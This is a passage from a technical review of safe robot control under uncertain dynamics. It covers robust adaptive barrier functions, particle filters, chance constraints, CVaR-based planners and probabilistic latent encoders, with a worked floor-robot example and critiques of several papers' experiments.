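Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, removed most of this restriction by also using a bound on the estimation error. In the simplest case, where the unknown forces act through the same channels as the motors, the controller must choose an action u that satisfies

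ḣ(x, θ̂, u) ≥ −α( h(x) − ½ ϑ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹ϑ̃ ).

The left side is the rate of change that the model predicts with the current estimate θ̂. On the right, ϑ̃ is a vector of the largest possible estimation errors, which the controller can obtain from its belief set. Γ is a matrix of adaptation gains, which set how fast θ̂ changes. With a single unknown parameter and a gain γ, the subtracted term is ϑ̃²/(2γ). It acts as a reserve. Once the margin has fallen to this level, the controller may choose only actions that its model predicts won't reduce the margin further. Halving the error bound cuts the reserve to a quarter.

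A prediction based on a wrong estimate can still support a safety guarantee. With one parameter, let e = θ − θ̂ be the unknown error and let ψ be the increase in ḣ per unit of θ. The true rate of change is then the predicted rate plus ψe. The proof uses h − e²/(2γ) instead of h alone. If the estimate changes at the rate −γψ, the second term contributes −ψe to the rate of change, which cancels the unknown part. The whole quantity therefore changes at the predicted rate, and if it never becomes negative, neither does h.

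This update rule moves the estimate θ̂ towards values for which the predicted margin falls faster, so θ̂ becomes more pessimistic whether or not it gets closer to the true θ. Accuracy has to come from the belief set, which reduces ϑ̃.

The reserve can be large. In *High Order Tuners for Adaptive Safety of Robotic Systems*, Mirtaba and Cohen (2026) simulate an object that must stay within 1 unit of the origin while two unknown parameters affect its acceleration. The error bound is 14.14 and the gain is 250, so the reserve is 14.14²/500, or 0.4. Their margin is roughly 1 − x² when the object is at rest, so the reserve begins 0.77 units from the origin. If data halved the error bound, the reserve would begin at 0.95.

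Other versions cover more systems. *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2022) uses the same error bound for constraints that the action affects only indirectly, as when a robot controls its acceleration but has to limit its position. Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*, also allow the unknown parameters to change how strongly an action works, and use set-membership estimation to tighten the initial bounds. These methods still don't quite fit the floor robot, because μ caps its deceleration instead of adding or scaling a force. But μ is the only unknown, so the robot can compute its margin with the lowest μ left in the set.

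### Controllers that act in steps

The inequality above assumes continuous time, whereas a real controller measures and acts at intervals. Liu, Alan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate*, replaced the rate of change with the change over one step. Writing B for the margin and f for the predicted next state, their condition is

B(f(x, u, θ̂), θ̂) − B(x, θ̂) − Lw̄ − E ≥ −α( B(x, θ̂) − ε²/(2λ) ).

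Here ε is the distance from θ̂ to the farthest point of the current belief set, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Γ, which serves as the gain γ. The term Lw̄ accounts for the largest disturbance, where L is the most B can change per unit change in the state. E accounts for the parameter error and the jump in θ̂ between steps, so it goes to zero if the set shrinks to a point and the estimate settles. The filter works with any estimator that supplies a point estimate, a set that contains the true parameter value, and a limit on how far the estimate can jump, so engineers can design the estimator and the filter separately.

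Liu and colleagues simulated a car with a target speed of 30 m/s that had to stay at least 1.8 s behind another car travelling at 22 m/s. The controller was given only a range for the other car's speed, 20 to 32 m/s, and a range for its own car's drag coefficient, 0.1 to 0.6. An adaptive predictive controller without a filter let the gap fall below 1.8 s. With the new filter it kept the gap, and the estimates approached the true values. A filter designed for the worst case and a robust adaptive predictive controller also kept the gap, but reacted later and had to brake harder from about seven seconds onwards.

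The guarantee keeps B positive only as computed with the estimate θ̂. This is enough for the car, because its B is computed from the gap and the car's own speed, with no unknown parameter. The floor robot's stopping margin depends on μ, so the robot can still crash if the true μ is lower than the estimate, even when the margin computed with the estimate is positive.

### A polishing robot

Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment*, tested the continuous-time method on a real robot. A robot that polishes metal should remove material at a steady rate, and that rate depends on the force divided by the contact area. The area changes when the tool passes over an edge, so the allowed range of force changes too. The unknown parameters were the stiffness and damping of the contact.

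In simulation, the true values were 1400 and 70, while the controller started from 1000 and 10. An ordinary barrier function, which took those starting values as correct, let the force leave its allowed range. The robust adaptive version kept it inside. A UR10e robot arm polishing a flat aluminium plate gave the same result, even though Kim and Sloth had deliberately set the target force outside the allowed range. (Strictly, their theorem permits a small excess that grows with the disturbance.)

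Kim and Sloth also ran the robust version with and without set-membership updates. The updates reduced its conservatism, measured by the average value of the barrier function, by about 48% in simulation and 30% on the robot. The smaller gain on hardware makes sense, because real data contain more unexplained error. They used a noise bound of 0.0008 in simulation and 0.35 on the robot, which they say should be tuned to the disturbances, the sensor noise and whatever the model leaves out. A tuned bound can work well, but it weakens the theorem's guarantee, because the theorem assumes that the bound is true.

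### What the high-order tuner changes

Robust adaptive barrier functions also restrict where the robot can start. Its initial safety margin must be at least the squared initial estimation error divided by 2λ, where λ is the gain. If the robot cannot start further from danger or with a better estimate, its designers have to raise the gain. In Mirtaba and Cohen's example, the gain has to be at least 228. Engineers usually avoid such high gains because they amplify sensor noise, push motors to their limits and can cause oscillation.

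Mirtaba and Cohen keep the high gain but smooth the estimate before the controller uses it. A fast intermediate estimate follows the usual update rule, and β sets how closely the smoothed copy follows it. In their example β is 0.05, so the effective gain is 12.5 instead of 250. Because the smoothed estimate lags behind, the controller must add 2‖ψ‖²/β to the right side of the inequality, where ‖ψ‖ is the size of the margin's sensitivity to θ. Slower adaptation therefore requires more caution when θ strongly affects the margin.

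With the same gain, the old and new methods both kept the object within its limit, but the new one used smoother commands and less effort. It also kept both joints of a simulated two-link arm within 30° when the desired motion reached 45°. The reserve and the starting condition still depend on the error bound, so the tuner does not reduce what the robot has to learn. Mirtaba and Cohen have tested it only in simulation. A real arm, with sensor noise and unmodelled vibration, would test more directly whether it solves the problem with high gains.

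### How far the caution wears off

Researchers who combine robust control with set-membership estimation argue that its caution is temporary, in response to the usual complaint that it makes a robot prepare for conditions it will almost never meet. Liu and colleagues show that when the reserve is computed from the width of the belief set, the region where the robot may operate can only grow. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Rai, Meier and Shih, 2020) follows the same pattern with reachability analysis, starting from a conservative safe set and updating it as data about the robot arrive. The polishing results suggest that the gain on real hardware can be substantial.

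The noise bound strongly affects how much caution remains. Suppose the floor robot's sensor error never exceeds 0.3 m/s², but its designers allowed for 1 m/s² to be safe. If the true deceleration is 6 m/s², every reading falls between 5.7 and 6.3. Even after a million hard stops, the robot can't rule out anything between 5.3 and 6.7 m/s², so μ could still be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.68. Set-membership estimation doesn't average the readings, and more data can't make up for a loose bound. A bound that is too tight is worse, because it can exclude the true value without ever producing an empty set.

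Simplifying the computation makes the controller more cautious. Finding the exact distance ε to the farthest point of the set is a hard optimisation problem, so Liu and colleagues suggest adding up the errors in the separate parameters instead. With ten equally uncertain parameters, this sum is about three times the true distance, and the reserve, which depends on the square of the distance, becomes ten times larger.

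The reply also assumes that the robot moves in ways that reveal θ. Liu and colleagues state that their safety guarantee does not require the estimate to converge, and that convergence usually takes sufficiently varied motion, perhaps with noise deliberately added to the commands. A polishing tool that presses steadily reveals the stiffness of the surface but not its damping. If the floor robot always brakes at 1.5 m/s², the range for μ is still 0.2 to 0.8 after a thousand stops. Caution makes this more likely, since a robot that expects a wet floor has good reason to brake gently. The predictive controllers of Petrenz and colleagues and of Köhler and colleagues also plan as if the present set will last for the whole horizon, so their plans don't account for the higher speed that braking hard now would allow later. Planning for that benefit requires a different kind of controller. The floor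 robot could drive on dry rubber at 1.40 m/s for years without hitting a wall, but also without collecting the data to show that it could go twice as fast.

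## How does a probability distribution set the degree of caution?

A belief set gives the floor robot the same speed limit whether wet floors are common or very rare. With a posterior, the controller can take a bigger risk when the dangerous values are very unlikely. The controller needs a way to compute the posterior and a rule that turns it into a limit on the robot's actions. With the same belief about the floor, common rules give speed limits from 1.40 to 2.80 m/s.

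### Weighted guesses

The usual tool for computing a posterior over a hidden parameter is the particle filter, which keeps a list of weighted guesses, or particles, with weights that add up to 1. After each action, the filter uses the model to work out how probable the new measurement z would be if each guess were correct. This probability is the guess's likelihood. The filter multiplies each weight by the likelihood and then rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1:

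wᵢ ← wᵢ p(z | θᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(z | θⱼ).

Suppose the floor robot has five particles, at μ = 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, each with a weight of 20%. It brakes hard and measures 4.9 m/s² with a sensor whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The weight on μ = 0.5 rises to 59%, the weights on 0.35 and 0.65 stay at about 20% each, and the weights on 0.2 and 0.8 fall to just under 1% each. Gentle braking would have left all five weights unchanged.

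After many updates, a few particles have almost all the weight, and updating the rest wastes computation. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ², which is 5 for five equal weights and 2.4 after the hard stop. When it falls below a threshold, often half the number of particles, the filter resamples. It draws five new particles from the old ones, with probabilities equal to their weights, and gives each a weight of 20%. A typical draw contains three copies of 0.5 and one each of 0.35 and 0.65.

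There is a 96% chance that no copy of the 0.2 guess, which has a weight of 0.8%, survives this draw. Losing it hardly affects the average, but leaves the robot with no guess that would make it slow down for a wet floor.

Resampling causes less trouble when the particles represent something that moves, such as the robot's position, because random motion separates the copies. Copies of a fixed parameter stay identical, so each round of resampling can only reduce the number of different values. *Parameter Learning and Change Detection Using a Particle Filter With Accelerated Adaptation* (2018) shows a case where only four values remained. *On off-line and on-line Bayesian filtering for uncertainty quantification of structural deterioration* (2022) calls this loss of variety the greatest obstacle to estimating fixed parameters with particle filters. Its remedy is to fit a smooth distribution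 to the weighted particles and draw new ones from it. The review *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models* (2014) remarked that many practitioners seemed to have overlooked the related problem of degeneracy.

### Limiting the chance of failure

A chance constraint requires the robot to stay safe with at least a stated probability. If M is the safety margin and ε is the acceptable chance of failure, the controller may choose only actions for which

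Pr(M ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

The floor in the earlier example is wet one day in ten, and a wall is half a metre away. If ε is 9%, the robot must be able to stop on a wet floor, so its limit is 1.40 m/s. If ε is 10%, it can ignore the chance of a wet floor and drive at 2.80 m/s. On a wet floor, it would hit the wall at 2.4 m/s if it were driving at 2.80 m/s, but at less than 0.2 m/s if it were driving at 1.41 m/s. Under the chance constraint, the two speeds count as equally safe because the probability of contact is 10% at both.

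The limit changes more gradually when the belief is spread over many values. Vaskov, Quirynen and colleagues (2023), in *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a filter with 100 particles to estimate the grip of a car's tyres. Their controller reduces the particles to a mean and a covariance, then predicts how uncertainty about grip will spread into uncertainty about the car's motion. If c is a quantity that must stay below zero, such as how far the car is past the edge of the road, the controller requires

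c + νσ ≤ 0,

where σ is the predicted standard deviation of c. The number ν depends on ε and on the assumed shape of the distribution. For ε = 5%, it is 1.64 for a bell curve and 4.36 if the distribution could have any shape. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, the car would therefore plan to stay either 16 or 44 cm from the edge. This is constraint tightening again, but the size of the reserve now depends on a probability instead of the worst value in a set. Vaskov and colleagues used the smaller number, so their 95% depends on the bell curve being approximately right.

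Vaskov and colleagues simulated a car making nine double lane changes, with the middle three on snow and the rest on dry asphalt. The surface changed while the car was driving straight, when its motion gave no evidence about sideways grip. A controller that assumed asphalt throughout lost control after reaching the snow in every simulation. The probabilistic controller substantially reduced constraint violations and the overall value of the cost function compared with several other predictive controllers. It needed at most about 40 ms per step on a processor like those in cars, which is fast enough for a controller that acts 20 times a second. However, it does not guarantee the 95% it aims for, because the planner can exceed its limits, though this is heavily penalized. Without that allowance, an unexpected disturbance could leave it with no plan.

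### How bad the worst cases are

The threshold behind a chance constraint is called value-at-risk (VaR). For a loss L and a confidence level β, VaR_β(L) is the smallest number that L stays at or below with probability at least β. Requiring VaR_β(L) ≤ 0 is the same as requiring L ≤ 0 with probability at least β.

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives an example in which minimising value-at-risk (VaR) leads a robot to choose a far worse controller. One controller has costs of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another has costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion with the same probabilities. At β = 0.7, the VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so the robot chooses the second. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) avoids this by averaging the costs in the worst 30% of outcomes, which gives 2.67 for the first and nearly seven billion for the second.

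The formal definition is

CVaR_β(L) = min over η of { η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / (1 − β) }.

The best η is the point where the worst 1 − β of outcomes begins, and the second term adds the average amount by which those outcomes exceed it. At 1.77 m/s, the floor robot stops in 0.2 m on a dry floor and 0.8 m on a wet one. For β = 0.8, η is 0.2 m. The excess is 0.6 m on a wet floor and zero on a dry one, so with a 10% chance of a wet floor it averages 0.06 m. Dividing by 1 − β = 0.2 gives 0.3 m, and adding η gives a CVaR of 0.5 m. This is the average stopping distance over the worst 20% of cases, half of which are on wet floors and half on dry ones.

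For this belief, the rules give the following limits half a metre from the wall:

| Rule | Highest speed | Speed at the wall if the floor is wet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the wall at most 10% | 2.80 m/s | 2.4 m/s |
| Average stopping distance at most 0.5 m | 2.46 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| CVaR over the worst 20% at most 0.5 m | 1.77 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| CVaR over the worst 10% at most 0.5 m | 1.40 m/s | stops in time |

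The last limit is the same as the belief set's, because the worst 10% is now all wet floors. The two rules differ when wet floors are rarer. If the floor were wet one day in a hundred, the limit from CVaR over the worst 10% would be 2.46 m/s, and at one day in a million it would be almost 2.80 m/s. CVaR thus covers the whole range between planning for the average and planning for the worst case.

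Majumdar and Pavone argue that any sensible measure of a robot's risk should satisfy six conditions, and CVaR satisfies all of them. VaR fails one, which requires the risk of two activities together to be no more than the sum of their separate risks. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) likewise lists CVaR, but not VaR, among the coherent risk measures, which satisfy the first four of these conditions. Adding a variance penalty to the mean cost is common in robotics, but it is a worse measure of risk. Suppose one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same disturbances. The first controller's cost is never higher than the second's, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, so a robot minimizing that sum picks the second.

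CVaR also offers some protection against errors in the belief. The average over the worst 20% of outcomes equals the highest average that can result from multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to five. A limit of 1.77 m/s therefore keeps the average stopping distance within half a metre even if wet floors are five times as common as the robot's belief implies. CVaR does not protect against possibilities that the belief omits, because their probability remains zero when multiplied by five.

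A drawback of CVaR is that good outcomes in the tail can offset bad ones. At 1.77 m/s, the robot has 0.3 m to spare on a dry floor and needs 0.3 m more than it has on a wet one. The average is just acceptable, even though the robot would hit the wall on the wet floor. But if the controller gave no credit for spare room, it could keep the average violation at zero only by allowing no violations at all, which is the worst-case rule.

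### Simulating many possible worlds

Controllers for arms and hands often plan by trial and error in a physics simulator, because contact makes the equations hard to solve directly. One popular method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), adds random changes to the current plan, simulates the resulting plans, and averages the changes, giving much more weight to those that led to low costs. *Model-based Generalization under Parameter Uncertainty using Path Integral Control* (Abraham, Handa and colleagues, 2020) extends MPPI to unknown parameters by running an ensemble of simulators, each with a different θ. The method weights each simulator by how well it has predicted the robot's recent motion, and adds noise to the θ values when it resamples them so that they do not all become identical.

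The method worked well on a real Franka robot arm pushing a block of unknown mass and friction. The arm began with light taps and then pushed the block to its target as the data accumulated. It estimated the mass at 0.256 kg when the true value was 0.164 kg, because a heavier block and a rougher table can have much the same effect on a push. In another test, the arm had to open a drawer without being told whether it slid or swung on a hinge. The belief did not change until the handle moved, and then it quickly settled on sliding. In simulation, a robot hand turning a die did about as well as one given the exact strength of its motors, while a controller given the wrong values did much worse.

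The method is designed to minimize average cost, so it sets no limit on rare bad outcomes. It also tries each random plan in only one simulator. This saves computation, but the controller can't calculate a CVaR, which requires results for the same plan under different values of θ.

### A controller with a CVaR constraint

The 2026 controller by Enwerem and colleagues tries every plan under every sampled value of θ. It looks for the sequence of actions that minimises

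E[J] + λ CVaR_β(J)

subject to CVaR_β(−M) ≤ 0.

J is the cost of the planned motion, M is its smallest safety margin, and λ sets how much high-cost outcomes count beyond their effect on the average. The first line deals with performance and the second deals with safety, and each can have its own β. For the floor robot, −M is the stopping distance minus 0.5 m, so the second line is the CVaR rule from the table.

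The constraint implies that the robot is safe with probability at least β. The average of the worst outcomes cannot be lower than the point where they begin, so VaR_β(−M) ≤ CVaR_β(−M). If the CVaR is at most zero, so is the VaR. By the definition of VaR, −M is then at most zero, and M at least zero, with probability at least β. This probability is calculated from the belief, which may be wrong.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a robot hand in a physics simulator, so the controller approximates it with MPPI. At each step it does the following:

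1. It updates the particle weights using the latest measurement and draws 16 values of θ.
2. It makes 64 candidate plans by adding random changes to the previous plan.
3. It simulates each plan under all 16 values, which takes 1,024 simulations.
4. It scores each plan by its average cost, plus half the average of its worst costs, plus 250 times the CVaR of −M if that is positive.
5. It averages the changes, giving most weight to the plans with the best scores, and applies the first action of the result.

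Step 4 turns the hard constraint into a penalty, so the controller could still favor a plan that violates the constraint if it scores well enough otherwise. The controller also hasn't simulated the final plan, which is a blend of other plans. A blend of safe plans can be unsafe, for example when it averages passing an obstacle on the left with passing it on the right. Enwerem and colleagues state that the sampled controller does not guarantee the original constraint.

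### The stowing test

The test simulated a warehouse job. A robot arm with a multi-fingered hand had to put a box 62.5 mm wide into a bookcase slot 80 mm wide, which leaves 8.75 mm on each side. A camera estimated the slot's position with a standard deviation of 12 mm in each direction. If the arm aimed at the first estimate, the box would be within its sideways clearance only a little over half the time. The safety margin combined the distance to the shelf and other objects, the contact force and the load on the grip.

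Enwerem and colleagues ran 11 randomised trials at each of three risk settings, and compared them with a controller that used only the mean of the posterior:

| Controller | Success | Contact with the surroundings | Largest contact force |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.50 | 55% | 27% | 1,118 N |
| β = 0.90 | 73% | 0% | 0 N |
| β = 0.95 | 82% | 0% | 0 N |
| Point estimate | 50% | 0% | about 1 N |

The 1,118 N figure comes from a simulator that nobody had calibrated against real contact forces, so it indicates a severe collision but is not a reliable measure of the force. Caution usually reduces performance, as it does for the floor robot, but here the more cautious settings also finished the task more often, perhaps because a box that hits the edge of the slot is unlikely to go in.

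The evidence for this pattern is weak, though. The robot succeeded in nine of 11 trials at β = 0.95 and six of 11 at β = 0.50. If the setting made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 36% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The evidence on contact is somewhat stronger. Contact occurred in three of 11 trials at the lowest setting and none of 22 at the two higher ones. This would happen by chance about 3% of the time, but that figure overstates the evidence because the two higher settings were combined after the results were seen. Even with no contact in 11 trials, the true contact rate at a setting could be over 20%.

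Some of the figures are hard to interpret. A success rate of 50% isn't possible with 11 trials, since five successes would be 45% and six 55%. A negative margin is supposed to mean a violation, but the lowest recorded margin was negative at every setting, including −23.4 mm at the two settings with no contact. The margin's built-in 2 mm buffer is far too small to explain this discrepancy.

The experiment also doesn't show which part of the controller produced the improvement. Enwerem and colleagues raised β in the objective and the constraint together, so the results can't separate the effect of a greater aversion to poor outcomes from that of a stricter safety rule. The point-estimate controller differs in at least three ways. It uses one value of θ, has no CVaR term in its objective, and replaces the CVaR constraint with a requirement that the margin stay above −0.05. If that margin is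 in metres, the planned box could overlap the shelf by 5 cm. Enwerem and colleagues call this a chance-constrained baseline, but a constraint checked at a single value of θ contains no probability. They acknowledge that the comparison tests whole controllers rather than the separate CVaR terms. The baseline also had a contact rate of 0%, so the experiment doesn't show that keeping a full belief prevents collisions that a point estimate would cause.

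### Sixteen samples and a one-second guarantee

With only 16 particles, the controller's caution may not match the chosen β. The controller estimates CVaR by averaging the worst (1 − β) × 16 samples, rounded up. At β = 0.90 this is the worst two samples, and at β = 0.95 it is the single worst. If the samples are independent, there is a 44% chance that none of them comes from the worst 5% of the belief. On the floor that is wet one day in ten, all 16 samples would be dry 19% of the time, and the robot would then drive at 2.80 m/s. A set of 100 samples would almost never be all dry.

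The probability guarantee also covers only one plan at a time, and the controller makes a new plan every 50 ms of simulated time. Enwerem and colleagues extend it to T successive plans by adding up the chances of failure, which gives a probability of at least 1 − T(1 − β) that all of them are safe. At β = 0.95, this lower bound falls to 5% after 19 plans, or 0.95 s, and to zero after 20. The true probability could be much higher because successive plans overlap and tend to succeed or fail together. For the formula to guarantee 95% over a ten-second task, which takes 200 plans, β would have to be 0.99975, and the controller would need about 4,000 particles to expect even one in the tail.

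Even with 16 particles, each plan took about 1.2 s to compute on one processor core, 24 times the 50 ms available. Running the simulations in parallel would save a lot of time, since they don't depend on one another. Vaskov and colleagues avoided this delay by reducing their particles to a mean and a covariance, but they lost the detailed shape of the distribution's tail.

CVaR can also make a robot's decisions inconsistent when it replans. Majumdar and Pavone describe a problem in which a plan's CVaR is unacceptable now but will be acceptable at the next step whatever happens in between, so a robot could reject a plan that it would be certain to accept a moment later. They recommend calculating risk one step at a time and building up the total from those steps, although they say the resulting number is harder to interpret. Enwerem and colleagues instead apply CVaR to the whole planned motion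 each time the robot replans, so their controller may have this inconsistency.

### Several kinds of friction at once

A mean and a covariance can be a poor summary when θ has a few distinct possibilities. The belief about the wet or dry floor has a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.18. A bell curve with the same mean and spread would put only about 0.1% of its probability at 0.2 or below, when the true figure is 10%. One alternative is a mixture of several bell curves, with one for each cluster of possibilities:

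p(θ) = Σₖ πₖ N(θ; mₖ, sₖ²),

where πₖ is the weight of the k-th curve, mₖ its mean and sₖ its standard deviation.

In *Variational Neural Belief Parameterizations for Robust Dexterous Grasping under Multimodal Uncertainty*, Enwerem, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2026) used a mixture of eight curves to represent the belief of a robot hand's controller about the object's position and orientation, and about the friction, stiffness, damping and slip at each finger. Neural networks update the belief from touch and camera data. Unlike a set of particles, a mixture changes smoothly when its parameters change, and so does the version of CVaR that the controller uses. The controller can therefore calculate which small change to the fingers' motion would reduce the risk most, without trying many random motions.

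They tested it in simulation on a cube and a box under three ranges of friction. The object's friction coefficient was between 0.4 and 1.0 in the first, between 0.15 and 1.2 in the second, and clustered around either 0.18 or 1.0 in the third. A grasp counted as robust if the hand lifted the object and then held it through more than half of 28 disturbances, which included pushes, twists and sudden drops in friction.

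The mixture controller produced robust grasps in 79%, 67% and 38% of episodes in the three ranges. A controller with a 100-particle filter achieved 67%, 39% and 28% and took about five or six times as long. A controller with a single bell curve achieved 75%, 63% and 42% in about half the mixture's time. Each range had 24 episodes (two objects, four risk levels and three random settings), so the mixture and the single curve differed by one episode in each. The single curve did better in the range with two clusters, where a mixture should be most useful.

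Adding CVaR to the single-curve controller changed none of its average results. Enwerem, Kalyanaraman and colleagues explain that the single curve cannot represent distinct contact conditions and that the CVaR term did not change which actions the controller chose. They also emphasise that the mixture predicted its failure rate to within 14 percentage points, while another baseline was off by as much as 58. However, the single curve was within 13 points, and both beliefs underestimated the failure rate in every range. On a real hand, where the uncertainty was about the object's position and not its friction, the mixture and the single curve each succeeded in all 12 trials. The mixture was slightly faster, with a median of 11.5 s against 14.2 s.

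These results favor smooth beliefs rather than small sets of particles, at least for speed, but they don't show that several curves help. One possible reason is how the controller chooses between them. According to the published algorithm, it designs one action for each curve and scores that action using samples from the same curve. For the floor robot, this would mean comparing a fast plan tested only on a dry floor with a slow plan tested only on a wet one. The controller would choose the fast plan unless its separate limit on the probability of failure excluded it.

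The task may also not have needed a mixture. A firmer grip probably helps whether an object is slippery or rough, so a controller that confuses the two can still choose a good action. The walking robot carrying a heavy bag on an unknown side would be a harder test, because the two possible sides call for opposite actions.

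## Can a learned policy carry uncertainty about its context?

Particles and bell curves over friction or mass rely on a physical model to check each guess against the data. A learned code has no such model, because only the networks trained with it can use a value like 1.3. Rapid Motor Adaptation and LOAD avoid the problem by giving the policy a single vector. A network can output a distribution over the code almost as easily, with one extra number per component. It is harder to make the policy act differently when that distribution is wide.

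### Multiplying bell curves

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, use a common type of probabilistic encoder. A network looks at each recent transition separately, including the state, the action, the next state, the reward and a cost for unsafe behaviour. For transition i, it outputs a mean mᵢ and a standard deviation sᵢ for each component of the code z. The encoder then multiplies the resulting bell curves, or Gaussian factors:

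q(z | data) ∝ Πᵢ N(z; mᵢ, sᵢ²).

The product is another bell curve, whose mean m and standard deviation s satisfy

1/s² = Σᵢ 1/sᵢ² and m = s² Σᵢ mᵢ/sᵢ².

Precise transitions count for more, the order of transitions doesn't matter, and each new one lowers the variance. Suppose one component of the floor robot's code happened to equal μ, and each hard-braking transition gave a factor with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation would be 0.05 after four of these transitions and 0.01 after a hundred. A transition with gentle braking should give a very wide factor.

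The network has to learn these widths indirectly. Han and Feng train the encoder mainly to help other networks predict future reward and cost. They also penalise the encoder when its output distribution is far from a standard bell curve, which discourages it from memorising the training environments.

The formula for s doesn't depend on whether the factors agree. If one transition gives 0.2 and another gives 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the product is centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the encoder becomes more confident in a floor that matches neither reading. Two transitions that both gave 0.5 would produce the same belief. A belief set would become empty after such contradictory data, which would reveal a false assumption.

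Multiplying the factors also treats the transitions as independent, but they often share errors. Suppose a slight slope or a sensor offset adds the same error to every reading in a stop, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the rest of each reading's 0.1 error is independent. Averaging a hundred readings removes almost all of the independent error but none of the shared error, so the real error is about 0.05, while the encoder's figure is 0.01. If the robot uses the encoder's figure to plan for friction two standard deviations below 0.5, it will drive at 2.17 m/s half a metre from the wall, when it should drive at 1.98 m/s.

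Training can partly correct this. If the network widens each factor to 0.5, the product has the right width after a hundred transitions, but it is five times too wide after one transition and three times too narrow after a thousand. Transitions from several stops would help if the slope varied between them, but they wouldn't remove a constant sensor offset.

### A sample, the mean or the whole belief

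Two earlier systems introduced different ways to use such a distribution. Both came from meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. PEARL (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), which inspired Han and Feng's encoder, draws one value of z, acts as if it were true, and draws again after collecting more data. Han and Feng's policy receives only the mean, but VariBAD (Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues, 2021) gives its policy both the mean and the variance, so that policy can learn to act differently when uncertainty is higher.

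These choices matter when the robot has no evidence about a floor that is wet one day in ten. If it acts on a sample of μ, it drives at 2.80 m/s nine times out of ten. It crashes when the floor is wet and the sample is dry, which happens in 9% of runs, and it drives unnecessarily slowly on a dry floor in another 9%. If it acts on the mean, it drives at 2.69 m/s and crashes on every wet floor, which is 10% of runs. A policy that receives the whole belief can learn to drive at 1.40 m/s until it has evidence, but only if its training includes enough wet floors and a large enough penalty for hitting walls to make slowing down worthwhile.

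Sampling is more useful when failed attempts have minor consequences, because it makes the robot try different possibilities. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, simulated tasks such as sliding a brick with unknown friction and lifting an unevenly weighted bar. A PEARL-style method needed about five attempts on average to slide the brick successfully, compared with about ten for a policy that only imitated demonstrations.

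SCOUT, the method Li, Geng and colleagues propose, needed the fewest attempts on all five tasks in that benchmark, although it keeps a single vector rather than a distribution. It predicts the outcome of each action and adjusts the vector to reduce the prediction error. They point out that PEARL and VariBAD have no explicit error signal to correct a wrong code at deployment. The result suggests that checking predictions can matter more than representing uncertainty, at least when the robot can safely try again.

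### A risk level that falls as data arrive

Han and Feng's policy receives only the mean of z, which is a point estimate. Before it has any data, it receives a random draw from the prior instead. The controller gets its caution from a separate network, a distributional critic, which predicts the distribution of total future cost after an action.

The controller has a cost limit d and a risk level η between 0 and 1. It evaluates each action by the CVaR of its predicted cost at confidence level η, which is the ordinary average when η is 0. At each step, the controller does the following:

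1. The policy proposes an action from the state and the mean of z.
2. If the critic's average over the worst outcomes is at most d, the robot carries out that action.
3. Otherwise, the controller makes a series of small changes to the action, which raise the predicted reward and lower the predicted cost, until the action meets the limit or the controller reaches a maximum number of changes.
4. The robot moves a fraction η of the way from the original action to the revised one.

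The risk level therefore affects both the evaluation and the size of the correction. At η = 0.25, the robot applies only a quarter of the correction, so the final action may still exceed the limit. Computing five changes took about 3.5 ms on a desktop computer with a graphics card, well within the 50 ms control step.

However, the critic's distribution mainly describes how outcomes vary for a given code, not the belief about z. If the mean code represents a dry floor, most of the worst predicted outcomes are bad stops on a dry floor. The predictions may still include some uncertainty about the floor, because different training environments can produce similar codes. But raising η doesn't make the controller evaluate the other codes that its belief allows.

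### The deployment condition

Han and Feng's safety theorem compares the cost of a wrong code with the savings from caution. Let ε(N) be the average distance between the estimated code after N transitions and the value it would reach with unlimited data. Let L be the most that expected cost can change per unit of that distance. A wrong code can then add up to Lε(N) to the expected cost. If Δ(η) is the amount by which a risk level of η reduces expected cost, the condition is

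Δ(η) ≥ Lε(N).

More data reduce ε(N), so the controller can gradually lower η.

The theorem assumes that the real environment belongs to the family used in training, that the trained policy already meets the cost limit throughout that family, and that expected cost changes smoothly with the code. The last assumption is hard to satisfy near a wall. The limit applies to expected total cost, so an individual run can exceed it. A second theorem states that a suitable η exists once N passes some minimum, but it gives no guarantee for the first transitions, when the robot has the least information.

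Nobody can measure these quantities directly on a new robot, so Han and Feng estimate them in simulation. To estimate ε, they compute a reference code for each simulated environment from many transitions and measure its distance from the code computed from only N transitions. They estimate L by dividing differences in cost by differences in code, and Δ by running the policy with different values of η. They use the median of each estimate, whereas a cautious calibration would use high estimates of ε and L and low estimates of Δ. Each median is too optimistic for about half of the simulated environments, which makes it weak support for a safety condition.

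This calibration avoids one problem with the multiplied factors because it measures the encoder's actual error instead of relying on the variance the encoder outputs. It can therefore account for correlated transitions if the simulated transitions are as correlated as the real ones.

However, the schedule depends only on N, the number of transitions. The encoder uses the factor widths to weight the transitions, but the controller ignores the width of the final distribution. A thousand transitions of cruising would therefore lower the floor robot's risk level as much as a thousand transitions of hard stops. The count would also stay high if the robot drove onto a new surface. Han and Feng consider only environments that stay fixed during deployment, and suggest adding a detector for changes such as dry pavement becoming icy.

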